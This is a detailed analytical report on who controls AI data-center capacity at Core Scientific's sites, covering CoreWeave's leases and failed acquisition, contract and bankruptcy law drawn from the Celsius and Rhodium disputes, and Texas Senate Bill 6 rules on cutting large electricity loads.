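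Core Scientific said that failing to meet its obligations could lead CoreWeave to cancel or not renew its contracts. It did not say how serious a failure would have to be or how long the company would have to fix it. It also did not say what happens to the money CoreWeave has advanced if a contract ends early, or whether CoreWeave has a lien, a legal claim on the property that secures a debt. Without a lien, a tenant that had advanced hundreds of millions of dollars might have to seek repayment alongside the other unsecured creditors if its landlord went bankrupt again.

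### Denton, layer by layer

Denton has the largest power supply of Core Scientific's sites, at 394 MW, or 28% of the company's total at the end of 2025. If the site converts grid power into computing capacity at the company's average rate, it can support about 250 MW of computers. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, the hardware to fill it would cost about $7.6 billion.

| Layer | Who holds it | What it could stop | What it could reassign |
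|---|---|---|---|
| Land | City of Denton | Use of the site, if Core Scientific lost its ground lease | The land, after the lease ended |
| Electricity | Denton Municipal Electric, the city's utility | Grid power to the whole campus | The supply, if Core Scientific lost its contract |
| Buildings and operations | Core Scientific | Power and cooling to any hall | A hall, after CoreWeave's right to it ended |
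| Chips | CoreWeave | Any customer's access to the machines | Chips, from one customer to another |
| AI models and data | CoreWeave's customers | Their own work | Their computing time, among their own projects |

The city owns the land and the electric utility, so a dispute with it could threaten both the site and its power. Core Scientific can't respond by switching suppliers, as it might if it bought electricity from a private company that used someone else's wires. The city also has reason to avoid a dispute, because if Core Scientific left, the city would lose a tenant and a very large electricity customer and would have to find a new user for nearly 400 MW.

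Core Scientific has the most direct means of stopping the computers, because it runs the power, cooling and security. It could shut down one hall and leave the others running, which would be harder for the utility to do from outside the campus.

CoreWeave can reassign the chips without asking the city, the utility or Core Scientific, unless its licence restricts who may use the site. If CoreWeave left the halls idle, it would still pay Core Scientific in full, but the city would earn less from electricity sales unless the supply contract has a minimum charge.

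A patent case suggests how Core Scientific sees this division. Malikie Innovations sued it over cryptography patents, at first because of its bitcoin mining, and later sought to add claims about its AI data centers. In March 2026 Core Scientific brought CoreWeave into the case. It told the court that the claims involved equipment CoreWeave had placed in its buildings and that it merely allowed CoreWeave to use the space, according to Bloomberg Government's *Core Scientific Points to CoreWeave in Patent Suit* (2026). If the court finds that it infringed two of the patents, Core Scientific wants CoreWeave to be liable.

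Core Scientific has a reason to say this, since it wants someone else to pay. But the argument is consistent with its annual report, which says colocation customers run their own hardware. The company would also find it awkward to claim later that it had influence over what those machines do.

The last layer, CoreWeave's customers, is the hardest to identify. Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 merger agreement, describes them as enterprises and leading AI labs. Core Scientific's annual report names CoreWeave as the tenant but does not identify the customers whose models run at Denton. Those customers pay CoreWeave, so they would not normally appear in Core Scientific's accounts. A shutdown at Denton could therefore interrupt the work of an AI company that has no contract with Core Scientific and no direct claim against it.

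### When a hall is not ready

A landlord can also withhold capacity unintentionally, by not finishing the building on time. If a hall is two months late, CoreWeave can't use it during those months, just as if the landlord had switched it off. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave had leased 470 MW that it was not yet paying for, almost four times the amount in service. Some of that wait was inevitable, since Core Scientific had to rebuild several mines and bring the halls into service in stages.

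Core Scientific listed many possible causes of delay, including poor work by contractors, late transformers and generators, slow permits and bad weather. CoreWeave can also cause delays by changing a design, changing the order in which it wants halls delivered, or paying the construction bills late. A missed opening date therefore doesn't by itself show which company was at fault, and each could blame the other.

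When a hall is late, as in a shutdown, Core Scientific loses its fees and CoreWeave loses computing that could be worth several times those fees. If CoreWeave has already bought the chips, it must also store them and pay interest on the money it borrowed.

This gives Core Scientific a good reason to finish on time, and it did speed up in 2026. It had 120 MW in service at the end of 2025, after nearly two years of work, and added another 365 MW by the third-quarter results the next year, or roughly 36 MW a month.

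The new tenants may create a different problem. While CoreWeave was the only AI tenant, any transformer or electrician Core Scientific could find was likely to help finish one of CoreWeave's halls. Now AMD and others are also waiting for halls. By choosing which project gets scarce equipment first, Core Scientific can effectively move capacity from one tenant to another before the halls are built. Delivery deadlines in the contracts would limit this only if the penalties for missing them are large enough to influence that choice.

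### CoreWeave's attempt to buy its landlord

On July 7, 2025, CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific in an all-stock deal. Core Scientific's shareholders would receive 0.1235 of a new CoreWeave share for each share they held, valuing Core Scientific at about $9 billion, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Agreement to Acquire Core Scientific* (2025). The law firm, which advised CoreWeave, said the deal would help CoreWeave "verticalize" its data centers, meaning that it would own more of the infrastructure that supports its chips.

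CoreWeave would have gained about 1,300 MW of gross power capacity, with potential to add another 1,000 MW or more, according to Davis Polk. The price was about $6.9 million per gross megawatt that Core Scientific already had, although most of the sites were still used for crypto mining or under construction. Much of the value must have been in the grid connections and in CoreWeave's own promise to pay $10.2 billion in fees.

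Had CoreWeave acquired Core Scientific, it would have controlled the breakers, the cooling plant and the maintenance staff at the Denton site as well as the chips. It could have decided which halls to finish first, and it would no longer have risked a landlord's default or a difficult lease renewal. The city of Denton would still have owned the land and supplied the power, so CoreWeave would have depended on the city as Core Scientific did.

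The deal would also have given CoreWeave control over capacity it had not leased. At the end of 2025, Core Scientific had 330 MW available for other tenants. As the owner, CoreWeave could have taken all of it or kept it from competing GPU clouds. Because Core Scientific stayed independent, it was free to sign AMD and another GPU cloud business the following summer.

Buying Core Scientific would have saved CoreWeave something closer to the landlord's profit than to the $10.2 billion in fees, because CoreWeave would have had to run the buildings and take on Core Scientific's debts. At the rate of the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific's colocation business earns a gross profit of about $320 million a year, which should grow as more halls open. CoreWeave would have paid for the purchase by giving Core Scientific's shareholders a stake in its own business.

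At a special meeting on October 30, 2025, the proposal did not receive the shareholder votes it needed, and Core Scientific ended the agreement the same day (Core Scientific, 2025). In its annual report, the company said only that shareholders had rejected the terms. It owed no termination fee, but it had spent $21.6 million on advisers.

One likely objection to the offer is that it would have paid shareholders in CoreWeave shares, so its value rose and fell with CoreWeave's share price. Core Scientific's shares closed at $17.07 on June 30, a week before the agreement. For 0.1235 of a CoreWeave share to be worth that much, CoreWeave's share price had to be at least $138. Below that price, shareholders would have received less than they could have sold their shares for before the announcement.

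Shareholders may also have expected the sites to become more valuable. AI companies were short of power, and Core Scientific had hundreds of megawatts left to lease. A shareholder who expected rents to rise had good reason to keep their shares instead of exchanging them for a small stake in a much larger, heavily indebted company.

### Which company needs the other more

CoreWeave supplied all of Core Scientific's colocation revenue in 2024 and 2025, but colocation was then a small part of the business. In 2025 it brought in $65.4 million, about a fifth of the company's revenue, while mining for its own account brought in 72%. Core Scientific would still have had most of its revenue if CoreWeave had left.

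Core Scientific's position is riskier now, even though it has found other tenants. Colocation provides 92% of its revenue, and until the new halls open, nearly all of that probably comes from CoreWeave. Ehsan (2026), in *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining*, cited the dominant tenant and the company's heavy debt as background to its exit from mining, and noted that the share price was still falling. At the end of 2025, the company owed $1,085 million on convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares. Holders of $625 million of the notes can demand repayment in December 2027, so a long interruption in rent before then could be dangerous.

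Core Scientific can't easily go back to mining either. When it signs a colocation contract, it generally commits to demolishing the old mining facilities at the site. It wrote off $122.9 million of property for this reason in 2024 and $11.4 million in 2025. The company had to correct its 2024 accounts because it had at first failed to write down the assets it planned to demolish, and the figure given here is the corrected one. Once the mine is gone, a site without a tenant earns nothing, which weakens the landlord's position in a dispute.

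CoreWeave is much larger than Core Scientific and has many other suppliers. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's revenue was $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of Core Scientific's colocation revenue that quarter came from CoreWeave, it would equal only about 6% of CoreWeave's revenue.

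CoreWeave could lose more than the fees suggest, though. To break even at the costs estimated earlier for recent Nvidia hardware, it would need to earn about $1.0 billion to $1.25 billion a quarter from 485 MW, or 28% to 34% of its revenue. The true share is probably lower, because some halls opened during the quarter and others may hold older chips. Even so, Core Scientific, which receives about 6% of CoreWeave's revenue, may be able to interrupt around 25% of it.

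CoreWeave also has little money to spare for an interruption. It paid $846 million in interest that quarter, or 23% of its revenue, and Global Data Center Hub put CoreWeave's free cash flow shortfall at $7.5 billion. Customers covered part of the shortfall by paying $2.1 billion in advance, more than the cash generated by CoreWeave's operations. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in these prepayments.

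AI companies therefore pay CoreWeave before they receive the computing, CoreWeave has likewise paid Core Scientific in advance, and Core Scientific uses the money to pay builders. CoreWeave can slow the construction of its own halls by withholding its share, but that would also delay the income it needs to serve its customers and pay its lenders.

The advances make it hard for either company to end the arrangement. At the end of 2025 Core Scientific had $311 million in cash and $222 million in bitcoin, together slightly less than the $554 million in fees that CoreWeave had already paid for future space. If a broken contract had forced Core Scientific to refund those fees at once, it would have had to borrow or sell other assets. CoreWeave would have had a large claim against a company that couldn't pay, and its chips would still have been in Core Scientific's buildings.

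A permanent break would probably hurt Core Scientific more, since it has few tenants and no mining business to return to, while a sudden shutdown would hurt CoreWeave more. Core Scientific should gain leverage as AMD and the other new tenants begin to pay, and CoreWeave should gain leverage if it can find enough spare capacity elsewhere to move its customers.

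## When a landlord may shut a tenant out

Core Scientific's staff could switch off CoreWeave's data halls, but its contract with CoreWeave determines whether it is allowed to. A tenant with possession of its premises can often stay for months after it stops paying, while a court considers the case, but a customer that has bought only a service could lose its power within days.

### Leases, licences and hosting agreements

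A lease gives the tenant possession of defined premises for a set period and a legal interest in the property. A licence gives the customer permission to use space that stays in the owner's possession. A hosting agreement, as bitcoin miners use the term, is a service contract under which the host houses, powers and often maintains the customer's machines. The customer may have a right to a certain number of megawatts but not to any particular room.

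A host is usually much more involved with the machines than a landlord is. In December 2022, Core Scientific hosted and ran more than 85,000 mining machines for about 15 customers, who owned the machines and received their bitcoin directly. Michael Bros, a senior vice president of the company, told a bankruptcy court that its technicians were available for repairs around the clock and that its software could instantly adjust the machines' voltage (*Declaration of Michael Bros in Support of the Debtors' Chapter 11 Petitions*, 2022).

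The type of contract matters most when something goes wrong. A landlord usually has to follow a statutory process to remove a tenant, which Quarles said takes two to six months. The tenant can defend itself in court and challenge the landlord's own conduct. A licence, however, may end as soon as the customer defaults, if its wording allows. The table compares the usual rules under US law, many of which a contract can change.

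| Event | Lease | Licence or hosting agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Customer defaults | Landlord needs a court process to evict | Owner may be able to end access at once |
| Term expires and customer stays | Landlord still has to evict | Owner can remove the customer and its equipment |
| Owner's lender forecloses | Tenant can stay if its lease predates the mortgage or the lender has agreed | Customer has no right to stay |
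| Owner rejects the contract in bankruptcy | Tenant can stay if its term has begun | Customer can claim damages |

Some AI contracts are plainly leases. In August 2025, TeraWulf agreed to lease property at Lake Mariner to Fluidstack, including the structures, equipment and fixtures. CoreWeave's position at Core Scientific is less clear, because it orders space under licensing agreements that Core Scientific reports as leases. The accounting treatment doesn't determine who has rights in the property. In a dispute, CoreWeave would probably have to show that it has exclusive possession of particular halls.

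The same building can have both tenants and licensees. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) includes a lease of a data center building to CoreWeave. Under the lease's definitions, a customer that installs its own equipment in CoreWeave's space is CoreWeave's licensee. That customer has weaker rights than CoreWeave, even though their machines may be in the same hall.

### From a missed payment to an empty hall

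A landlord normally responds to a default by sending a notice that identifies it, and a vague or inaccurate notice can undermine the landlord's later steps. Whinstone hosted machines for the bitcoin miner Rhodium at Rockdale, Texas, and one of its contracts required a termination notice to specify the breach. Judge Alfredo Pérez of the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas found in the *Interim Order on Phase 1 of Motion to Assume Executory Contracts* (2024) that Whinstone's notice lacked the necessary detail. He also relied on a Texas decision that a notice demanding more than the customer owes does not properly specify the default.

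The customer then has a cure period to fix the problem and keep its contract. In CoreWeave's lease from Applied Digital, a rent payment counts as late once it is ten business days overdue. Bishop and Kuschel note that data center tenants may ask for longer cure periods and extra notices because they invest so much in a site.

Some contracts also let the landlord suspend service. Two of Whinstone's agreements allowed this if Rhodium had not paid within three business days of learning that a payment was overdue. Suspension leaves the contract in force, so the customer can get its power back by paying. But the computers stop just as they would after termination, and the landlord doesn't have to wait for eviction.

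Termination ends the customer's right to the space or service. It often requires a material breach, meaning one serious enough to excuse the other party from performing. Judge Pérez considered how much of the expected benefit the landlord had lost, whether money could compensate for the loss, and how much the customer would forfeit. He also considered whether the customer had acted in good faith and was likely to cure the breach. An AI tenant with billions of dollars of chips in a hall would forfeit a great deal, which should make it harder for a landlord to terminate over a minor breach.

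The customer's equipment still belongs to its owner after termination. A landlord may have a lien on it for unpaid rent, under the contract or state law, but a lien doesn't allow the landlord to use the machines as its own. Two of Whinstone's contracts expressly barred it from claiming ownership of Rhodium's equipment. Lenders may also have claims on an AI tenant's chips, so a landlord that tried to sell them could face another dispute.

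### Promises that keep a tenant in place

Tenants usually want the landlord to promise quiet enjoyment, which means not interfering with their possession of the premises. In a data center, that promise protects the tenant much less if it covers physical access but not power and cooling. Tenants also try to limit the landlord's right to terminate the lease, even after a default, which Bishop and Kuschel describe as a major point of negotiation. For example, the parties might agree that the landlord can sue for unpaid rent but cannot take back the hall over a small debt.

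If the landlord defaults, a tenant may have a right of self-help, which lets it fix the problem itself, for instance by bringing in its own engineers to repair a cooling pump. Self-help and the right to replace the facility operator both depend on access to the equipment. At the Applied Digital building, the landlord's security includes round-the-clock guards, key cards and video surveillance, so CoreWeave's engineers could need the landlord's cooperation to get in.

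Tenants may also want to rebuild after a fire when the landlord does not. Office tenants can normally find another building, but a data center's permits and utility connections are hard to replace. According to Bishop and Kuschel, a data center tenant may therefore seek the right to rebuild at any point in the lease, even if it has to pay some of the cost.

A change of landlord can be as disruptive as a dispute with the existing one. CoreWeave's lease sets conditions for an acceptable buyer of the property or the lease. The buyer can't be a competitor of CoreWeave or in material litigation against it. It must have experience with similar facilities, including liquid cooling, or hire an operator that does. Its net assets must be at least as large as the landlord's were when the lease was signed. A buyer related to the landlord is exempt from these conditions.

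A tenant can also lose its space if the landlord stops repaying a mortgage. The lender may then foreclose, which means taking or selling the property to recover its money, and the new owner could remove a tenant whose lease ranked below the mortgage. To prevent this, tenants ask the lender for a non-disturbance agreement, in which the lender promises to respect the lease after a foreclosure and the tenant agrees in return to accept the new owner as its landlord. Tenants may also record a short memorandum of the lease in public records, so that lenders and buyers know about the lease.

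Quarles warned that lenders will not give a licensee a non-disturbance agreement, because a licence is not an interest in the property. A large customer might persuade a lender to make some other promise, but would have to negotiate that separately.

### When the landlord goes bankrupt

A customer that has paid every bill can still lose access if its landlord goes bankrupt. Many failing US companies file under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets them keep operating while they reorganize their debts. Section 365 of the Code allows the bankrupt company, with the court's approval, to keep or reject contracts that both parties still have to perform. Courts normally accept the company's decision if it reflects reasonable business judgment. To keep a contract on which it has defaulted, the company must cure the default and compensate the other party, or give adequate assurance that it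 will promptly do so. It must also show that it can perform the contract in future.

Rejecting a contract in bankruptcy breaches it but doesn't cancel it. An appellate panel took this view in a trademark case described by the law firm Proskauer, and the US Supreme Court adopted it in 2019 in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology*. The licensee in that case could keep using the trademark without help from its owner, but a hosting customer needs a continuous supply of power, so its machines stop when the host stops supplying it. The customer can claim damages, but it may have to share whatever money is left with the host's other creditors.

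Section 365(h) gives tenants of real property more protection. If a bankrupt landlord rejects a lease whose term has begun, the tenant can stay for the rest of the term and any renewals the lease entitles it to. The tenant keeps paying rent but can deduct the value of any damage caused by the landlord no longer meeting its obligations.

A colocation customer gets this protection only if its contract is a lease of real property, whatever the parties called it. Even then, the right to stay may not keep the computers running. A tenant with its own utility contract and operating staff could carry on largely as before, but one in a hall run by the landlord might be left with an unpowered room and a deduction from its rent, unless it could take over the power and cooling.

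The right to stay also doesn't cover halls under construction, because it applies only once the lease term has begun. If Core Scientific had gone bankrupt at the end of 2025 and rejected its agreements for the 470 MW that CoreWeave was still waiting for, CoreWeave would probably have had no right to stay in those halls, even if a court had treated the agreements as leases.

A bankrupt host can also sell its sites and transfer customer contracts to the buyer. Compute North (2022), a bankrupt hosting company, asked a Texas court for permission to sell assets free of most other claims and to assign selected contracts with them. Another company could then control the power to a customer's machines. If the buyer doesn't want a customer's contract, the old host can ask the court for permission to reject it.

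### Core Scientific and Celsius

Core Scientific used its power to reject contracts with one of its largest hosting customers, the mining subsidiary of the crypto lender Celsius. Celsius had placed 37,536 machines at Core Scientific's sites under two master services agreements, signed in December 2020 and December 2021. Those machines made up as much as 44% of all the machines Core Scientific hosted.

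When power prices rose sharply in 2022, Core Scientific said its contracts allowed it to pass the increase on to Celsius. Celsius filed for bankruptcy in New York that July and refused to pay the extra charges on bills sent after the filing. The filing triggered an automatic stay, which stops creditors from collecting old debts or seizing a bankrupt company's property without the court's permission. Core Scientific therefore risked violating the stay if it switched off Celsius's machines.

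Celsius said Core Scientific had broken the contract first. On September 28 it asked the New York court to hold Core Scientific in contempt for violating the stay. The Block's *Celsius Mining claims hosting provider Core Scientific violated bankruptcy terms* reported that Celsius accused the company of deploying machines late and wrongly passing on power charges. Celsius also said its machines got less power than the contract required, according to ABI's *Crypto Miner Core Scientific Flags Threat from Celsius Chapter 11 Dispute*.

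Core Scientific asked the same court in October to make Celsius pay. Failing that, it wanted permission to terminate the contracts or use its other remedies under them, or an order forcing Celsius to decide whether to keep or reject the contracts. The companies paused the litigation to negotiate, but Core Scientific kept running the machines at a loss of about $29,000 a day. By December, Bros put the unpaid charges at $1.4 million from before Celsius's bankruptcy and $5.5 million from after it, plus a new bill for $843,000.

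Core Scientific itself filed for bankruptcy on December 21, 2022, with about $4 million left in cash and other liquid funds. Bros partly blamed Celsius, but Celsius's unpaid bills were small compared with Core Scientific's more than $550 million of convertible notes and over $200 million of construction commitments. The price of bitcoin had also fallen by about 65% that year.

Bankruptcy gave Core Scientific a new way out of the dispute because it could ask its own court in Texas for permission to reject the Celsius contracts. It did so a week after filing. Celsius objected, but Judge David Jones ruled that the request did not violate the automatic stay on Celsius's property, Unchained reported. He called the objection a "strategic" move, according to CryptoNewz (2023).

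The Block's *Core Scientific will cut power to 37,000 Celsius miners* (2023) reported that Core Scientific and Celsius agreed on January 3, 2023, that Core Scientific would cut the power to Celsius's mining machines. According to ElevenFlo, which follows bankruptcy cases, the court approved the rejection of the contracts with immediate effect but left the companies free to keep disputing them. The shutdown therefore didn't establish which company was right about the electricity bills.

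Celsius had to collect its machines at its own expense by March 18, according to Blockworks' *Core Scientific To Switch Off Celsius’ Miners, Freeing Space for Other Clients* (2023). Core Scientific planned to give the space to other customers or use it for its own mining, and estimated that either would bring in about $2 million a month. More customers wanted hosting than it could accommodate, and it expected to install about 30,000 more of its own machines by April. Switching off Celsius's machines took a day, but Core Scientific might have had to wait more than ten weeks to refill all the space. At $2 million a month, that delay could have cost it almost $5 million.

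Core Scientific and Celsius argued over money for another eight months. In May 2023, Core Scientific contested a $4.7 million claim from Celsius and said Celsius owed it more than $11 million, according to BitDegree's *Core Scientific Objects $4.7 Million Administrative Claim from Celsius Network*. In a September settlement, Core Scientific agreed to drop its claims and sell Celsius its unfinished Cedarvale mining site in Texas for $45 million, subject to approval by both bankruptcy courts, according to Core Scientific's *Form 8-K* (2023).

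Celsius, which had lost its place at Core Scientific's sites, would get a site of its own for $45 million, paying $14 million in cash. It would cover the other $31 million by giving up its claims under the hosting contracts. That $31 million was about four times the power charges that Core Scientific had originally tried to collect. The companies negotiated this figure rather than having a court assess damages, and they may have had other reasons for choosing it, but it suggests that Core Scientific could have owed Celsius a substantial amount.

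### Whinstone and Rhodium

Whinstone tried to remove Rhodium without a bankruptcy court's help. In 2020 it had agreed to supply power to Rhodium's machines at a fixed price, mostly under ten-year contracts. One contract covered 30 MW and twenty more 5 MW each. Whinstone itself rented the Rockdale site. The bitcoin miner Riot bought Whinstone in 2021, and because the fixed price had become very favorable to Rhodium, Riot stood to gain if the contracts ended.

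Rhodium later accused Riot of wanting to replace the contracts with more expensive ones or use the space for its own mining, according to Chapter11Cases' *Bitcoin Miner Rhodium Proposes Full Recovery for Creditors*. Rhodium was a party to the dispute, but it cited Riot's regulatory filings. Whinstone's stated reasons were unpaid money, safety violations and spills of cooling fluid.

Most of the disputed money was a share of Rhodium's profits. Whinstone had once owned 12.5% of a Rhodium holding company, and it exchanged that stake for an equivalent share of revenue. Whinstone later calculated its share as though the holding company wholly owned the businesses that ran the machines, when it actually owned between 50% and 70% of each.

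In November 2023, after a court had sent the dispute to arbitration, Whinstone demanded at least $13.6 million, gave notice of termination and cut the power on the same day. Rhodium went to a county court, which held a hearing eight days later and ordered Whinstone to restore the power. Whinstone cut the power again in January after a spill, while that order was still in effect. An emergency arbitrator held a two-day hearing and ordered Whinstone to restore the power and Rhodium's access to the site. Rhodium estimated that the two shutdowns cost it about $9 million in lost bitcoin revenue, in addition to damaged equipment.

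In March 2024, an appeals court overturned the county court's order because it was not specific enough. Whinstone soon sent a second termination notice with a longer list of complaints. In August, Rhodium filed for bankruptcy and immediately asked to keep its contracts. It had invested about $150 million at Rockdale. One of its restructuring officers said leaving would mean finding a new site, dismantling the equipment and losing revenue during the move.

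Judge Pérez ruled in December 2024 that all 25 agreements between the companies were still in force. Under the profit-sharing method he accepted, Whinstone's own expert calculated that Rhodium had underpaid by less than $200,000, and Rhodium had overpaid by $1.5 million in 2021. Rhodium had also paid to clean up the spills, and Whinstone's operations manager had written that "it isn't reasonable to stop production every time" fluid spilled. The judge rejected Whinstone's other complaints because it had not given proper notice or had named the wrong company.

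Riot then agreed in April 2025 to end the contracts through a settlement worth $185 million in cash, shares and a returned deposit, according to ElevenFlo's *Rhodium Encore Riot Settlement Drives Liquidation Plan*. In return, Riot received 125 MW of capacity and Rhodium's property at the site. That comes to about $1.5 million per megawatt, although the price also covered equipment and the end of the litigation. A court approved Rhodium's plan to wind down in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Bitcoin Miner Rhodium Approved to Wind Down Operations* (2025).

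Rhodium also received money for its leased site at Temple, Texas. The buyer appears to have been its landlord, which paid $35 million and returned a $5.6 million deposit but did not take the mining machines, according to TheEnergyMag's *Rhodium Sold Temple Bitcoin Mine for $40M; co-CEO Departs* (2024). Rhodium had built only 50 MW there, although its lease allowed for 225 MW. At both sites, the right to use the power was valuable enough for the company seeking it back to be willing to pay.

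The two disputes had different outcomes partly because section 365 lets the bankrupt party choose whether to keep or reject a contract. Core Scientific, a bankrupt host, used it to get rid of a contract that was losing money, while Rhodium, a bankrupt customer, used it to defend contracts that were saving it money.

### How much of this applies to AI tenants

A dispute like the one with Celsius could happen at an AI data center, because AI tenants often pay for electricity separately too. A tenant that withheld 25% of the $35.1 million that Core Scientific billed for power in the second quarter of 2026 would owe more than Celsius did when Core Scientific cut it off. But Core Scientific now has much more cash than the $4 million it had in 2022, so it could better afford to wait for a court to decide.

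The space would also be harder to reuse. In 2023 Core Scientific could put its own mining machines where Celsius's had been, but it doesn't own AI chips that could replace CoreWeave's. It would need a new tenant with chips suited to the same cooling and power equipment. A landlord that also runs a GPU cloud, such as IREN, might refill a hall more easily and so have more reason to want one back.

Rising rents could give a bankrupt landlord a reason to reject its leases. It would gain most by rejecting old, cheap leases on finished halls, but section 365(h) protects those leases best. Licences have no such protection, so if Core Scientific went bankrupt again, it could matter a great deal whether CoreWeave was a tenant or a licensee. Core Scientific would still have to weigh any higher rent against the cost of replacing equipment that CoreWeave might own.

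The Rhodium settlement suggests that a landlord may do better by paying a customer to leave. Riot's payment of $1.5 million per megawatt equals about seven months of the rent that Anthropic has agreed to pay TeraWulf for the same amount of power, although Riot would have to build a suitable hall before it could charge similar rent. AI tenants would probably demand much more than Rhodium did, because they have more expensive equipment to move and may have promised the computing to customers of their own.

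AI tenants may also be less likely to give their landlords a lawful reason to shut them out. In a later *Form 8-K/A*, from March 2026, Applied Digital reported agreements to strengthen the credit of its tenants at two North Dakota buildings totaling 250 MW. A CoreWeave subsidiary took over lease obligations, and CoreWeave provided a $50 million letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the tenant doesn't) and guarantees that take effect in certain circumstances, according to TheEnergyMag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade*. Google has obtained an option to take over Fluidstack's lease at a site in Colorado City, Texas, according to an agreement published by Law Insider.

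Stronger terms don't prevent an illegal shutdown, though. Rhodium waited eight days for its first hearing, and the power went off again while a court order was in force. At a 100 MW AI hall, an eight-day outage could cost a GPU cloud about $23 million in sales, based on the earlier estimate of $86 million a month. The prospect of paying damages should deter most landlords, but the CoreWeave lease caps Applied Digital's liability at a redacted amount.

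The tenant's protections may not help its customers. If CoreWeave defaulted on its rent, an AI company that had paid CoreWeave in advance would normally have no right to keep the machines running by paying the landlord directly.

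## Utilities, grid operators and governments

A lease binds only the landlord and the tenant, and neither can keep a data center running if the utility cuts the power or a government closes the site. One such decision can stop every tenant on a campus, and the utility or government making it often doesn't know whose AI models run there.

### Firm and interruptible power

A supplier of firm power promises to deliver it at all times except in emergencies. Interruptible power costs less, and the contract usually sets how much notice the customer gets and how many hours a year the supplier can interrupt service. Core Scientific buys both kinds, so a site's capacity in megawatts doesn't show how much of its power is firm.

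If a contract allows 300 hours of interruptions a year, a bitcoin miner loses at most 3.4% of its computing, and may save money overall if the interruptions come when electricity is expensive. A data center that has promised its customers 99.99% availability can be down for only about 53 minutes a year. A landlord that converts a mine with interruptible power therefore has to negotiate for firm power or install enough generators to cover the interruptions.

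Some new AI sites may accept power interruptions to get connected at all. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid serving most of the state, adopted a new connection framework in June 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, the framework offers a connection route for large customers that let ERCOT cut their power use when local transmission lines are short of capacity.

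### Who holds the electricity contract

In a leased data center, the utility's customer is often the landlord. In a column on office leases, the trade magazine Mission Critical warned that a tenant in this position must rely on the landlord for all dealings with the utility. Few leases require the landlord to seek the best price. The landlord might choose a tariff designed for customers that can shift their use to off-peak hours, which a data center can rarely do.

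A landlord that holds the contract can also decide whether to join an interruptible program. The landlord may then be paid for interruptions that stop the tenant's computers. This conflict is weaker where the landlord passes on its electricity costs without a markup, as Core Scientific does, because the tenant benefits from the lower price. The conflict remains if the program pays the landlord separately.

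Mission Critical advised data center tenants to secure the right to buy power directly. A tenant with its own utility contract receives warnings of a power cut itself and decides how to respond, but it must also pay the deposits and minimum charges that utilities increasingly demand from large customers.

Former crypto miners have a good reason not to let a tenant hold the power supply contract. The grid connection is the most valuable thing many of them own, and a tenant that held the contract might be able to keep the power when its lease ended, or at least make it harder for the owner to pass the power on to the next tenant.

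### What Texas Senate Bill 6 requires

Half of Core Scientific's power capacity at the end of 2025 was in Texas, which had passed a law on large electricity users that June. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cited an ERCOT estimate that demand would grow by 130 to 150 gigawatts by 2030, compared with a peak of 86 gigawatts in 2024. One of the law's aims was to protect households from outages by making large users share the power cuts.

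The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* contains two powers to cut a data center's use of the grid, and they apply to different sites. One covers customers that request a new or expanded connection at a site whose total demand would exceed 75 MW, a threshold that the state's utility regulator can lower. If such a customer has backup generators that can serve at least half of the site's demand but can't export power to the grid, ERCOT can have the utility order the customer to run them or cut its use of the grid.

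ERCOT can give this order only after it has used all available market services other than those that stabilize the grid's frequency. The services it must use first include power plants held in reserve and customers paid to reduce their demand. *Regulatory Considerations for Large Loads Co-Locating with Natural Gas Generation*, by the law firm McGinnis Lochridge, also describes the provision as a limited emergency power over new or expanded sites. Oddly, the provision does not cover a site whose generators can serve 49% of its demand.

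The other power concerns firm load shed, the last resort in a shortage, when utilities cut off customers that have paid for firm power. It applies to customers that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, except some critical industrial and natural gas facilities. The statute sets no 75 MW threshold for this power. Before connecting such a customer, the utility must have a protocol for cutting its load and any equipment needed to do so, which Core Scientific describes as equipment for remote disconnection. The utility must consult the customer about the cut as far as feasible, but it doesn't need the customer's consent.

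The law also creates a voluntary program that pays customers of at least 75 MW to reduce their demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. Customers that already cut their use when wholesale prices rise can't join, which excludes many bitcoin miners.

Regulators have had to fill in the details. As of October 2025, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) had not decided whether the load-shedding provision needed its own rule. The commission adopted its standards for connecting large users on September 18, 2026. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the commission had dropped a non-refundable connection fee from its March proposal and given developers more time to reach their power milestones.

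The commission has been stricter about data centers that share a site with a power plant. In a case involving two electricity users beside a wind farm, it refused to let one stay online while the other was curtailed, according to Utility Dive. The commissioners reasoned that keeping one online would undermine the goal of making the wind farm's output available to the grid in an emergency.

### Whether a converted mine is a new connection

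Converting a crypto mine into an AI data center probably doesn't count as a new connection under Texas Senate Bill 6 if the site keeps the same grid connection and uses no more power. Core Scientific told investors that the law applies to customers with more than 75 MW at a single site, which would include its old mines at Denton and Pecos. But the law's connection standards apply only to customers that request a new or expanded connection.

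According to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025), an existing site needs a new study if it adds 75 MW or more of peak demand. A site that is already that large also needs one if it moves to, or adds, a connection on a different circuit. ERCOT does not list replacing mining machines with AI chips as a reason for a new study at an existing site, though it mentions that a change in equipment type can lead to one for projects still going through the interconnection process.

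| Texas requirement | Conversion with the same connection and power | Expansion by 75 MW or more |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT connection study | Not required | Required |
| Orders to run backup generators or cut use | Probably don't apply | Apply if the generators can serve half the site |
| Equipment for remote disconnection | Probably not required | Probably required, at least for the new supply |

At Pecos, Core Scientific is building new halls on a former crypto-mining site. A regulator could argue that a hall opening in 2027 is a load connected after 2025, even if its electricity comes through a substation that has run for years. But ERCOT's rules are based on megawatts and connection points rather than buildings, which favors the landlord.

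Smaller expansions are harder to classify. If a 300 MW mine adds 60 MW, the increase is below ERCOT's threshold for a new study. But the request is for an expanded connection at a site well above 75 MW, which seems to meet the statutory test. Core Scientific's plan to expand Pecos from 300 MW to about 1,500 MW raises no such doubt, since the increase is 16 times ERCOT's threshold.

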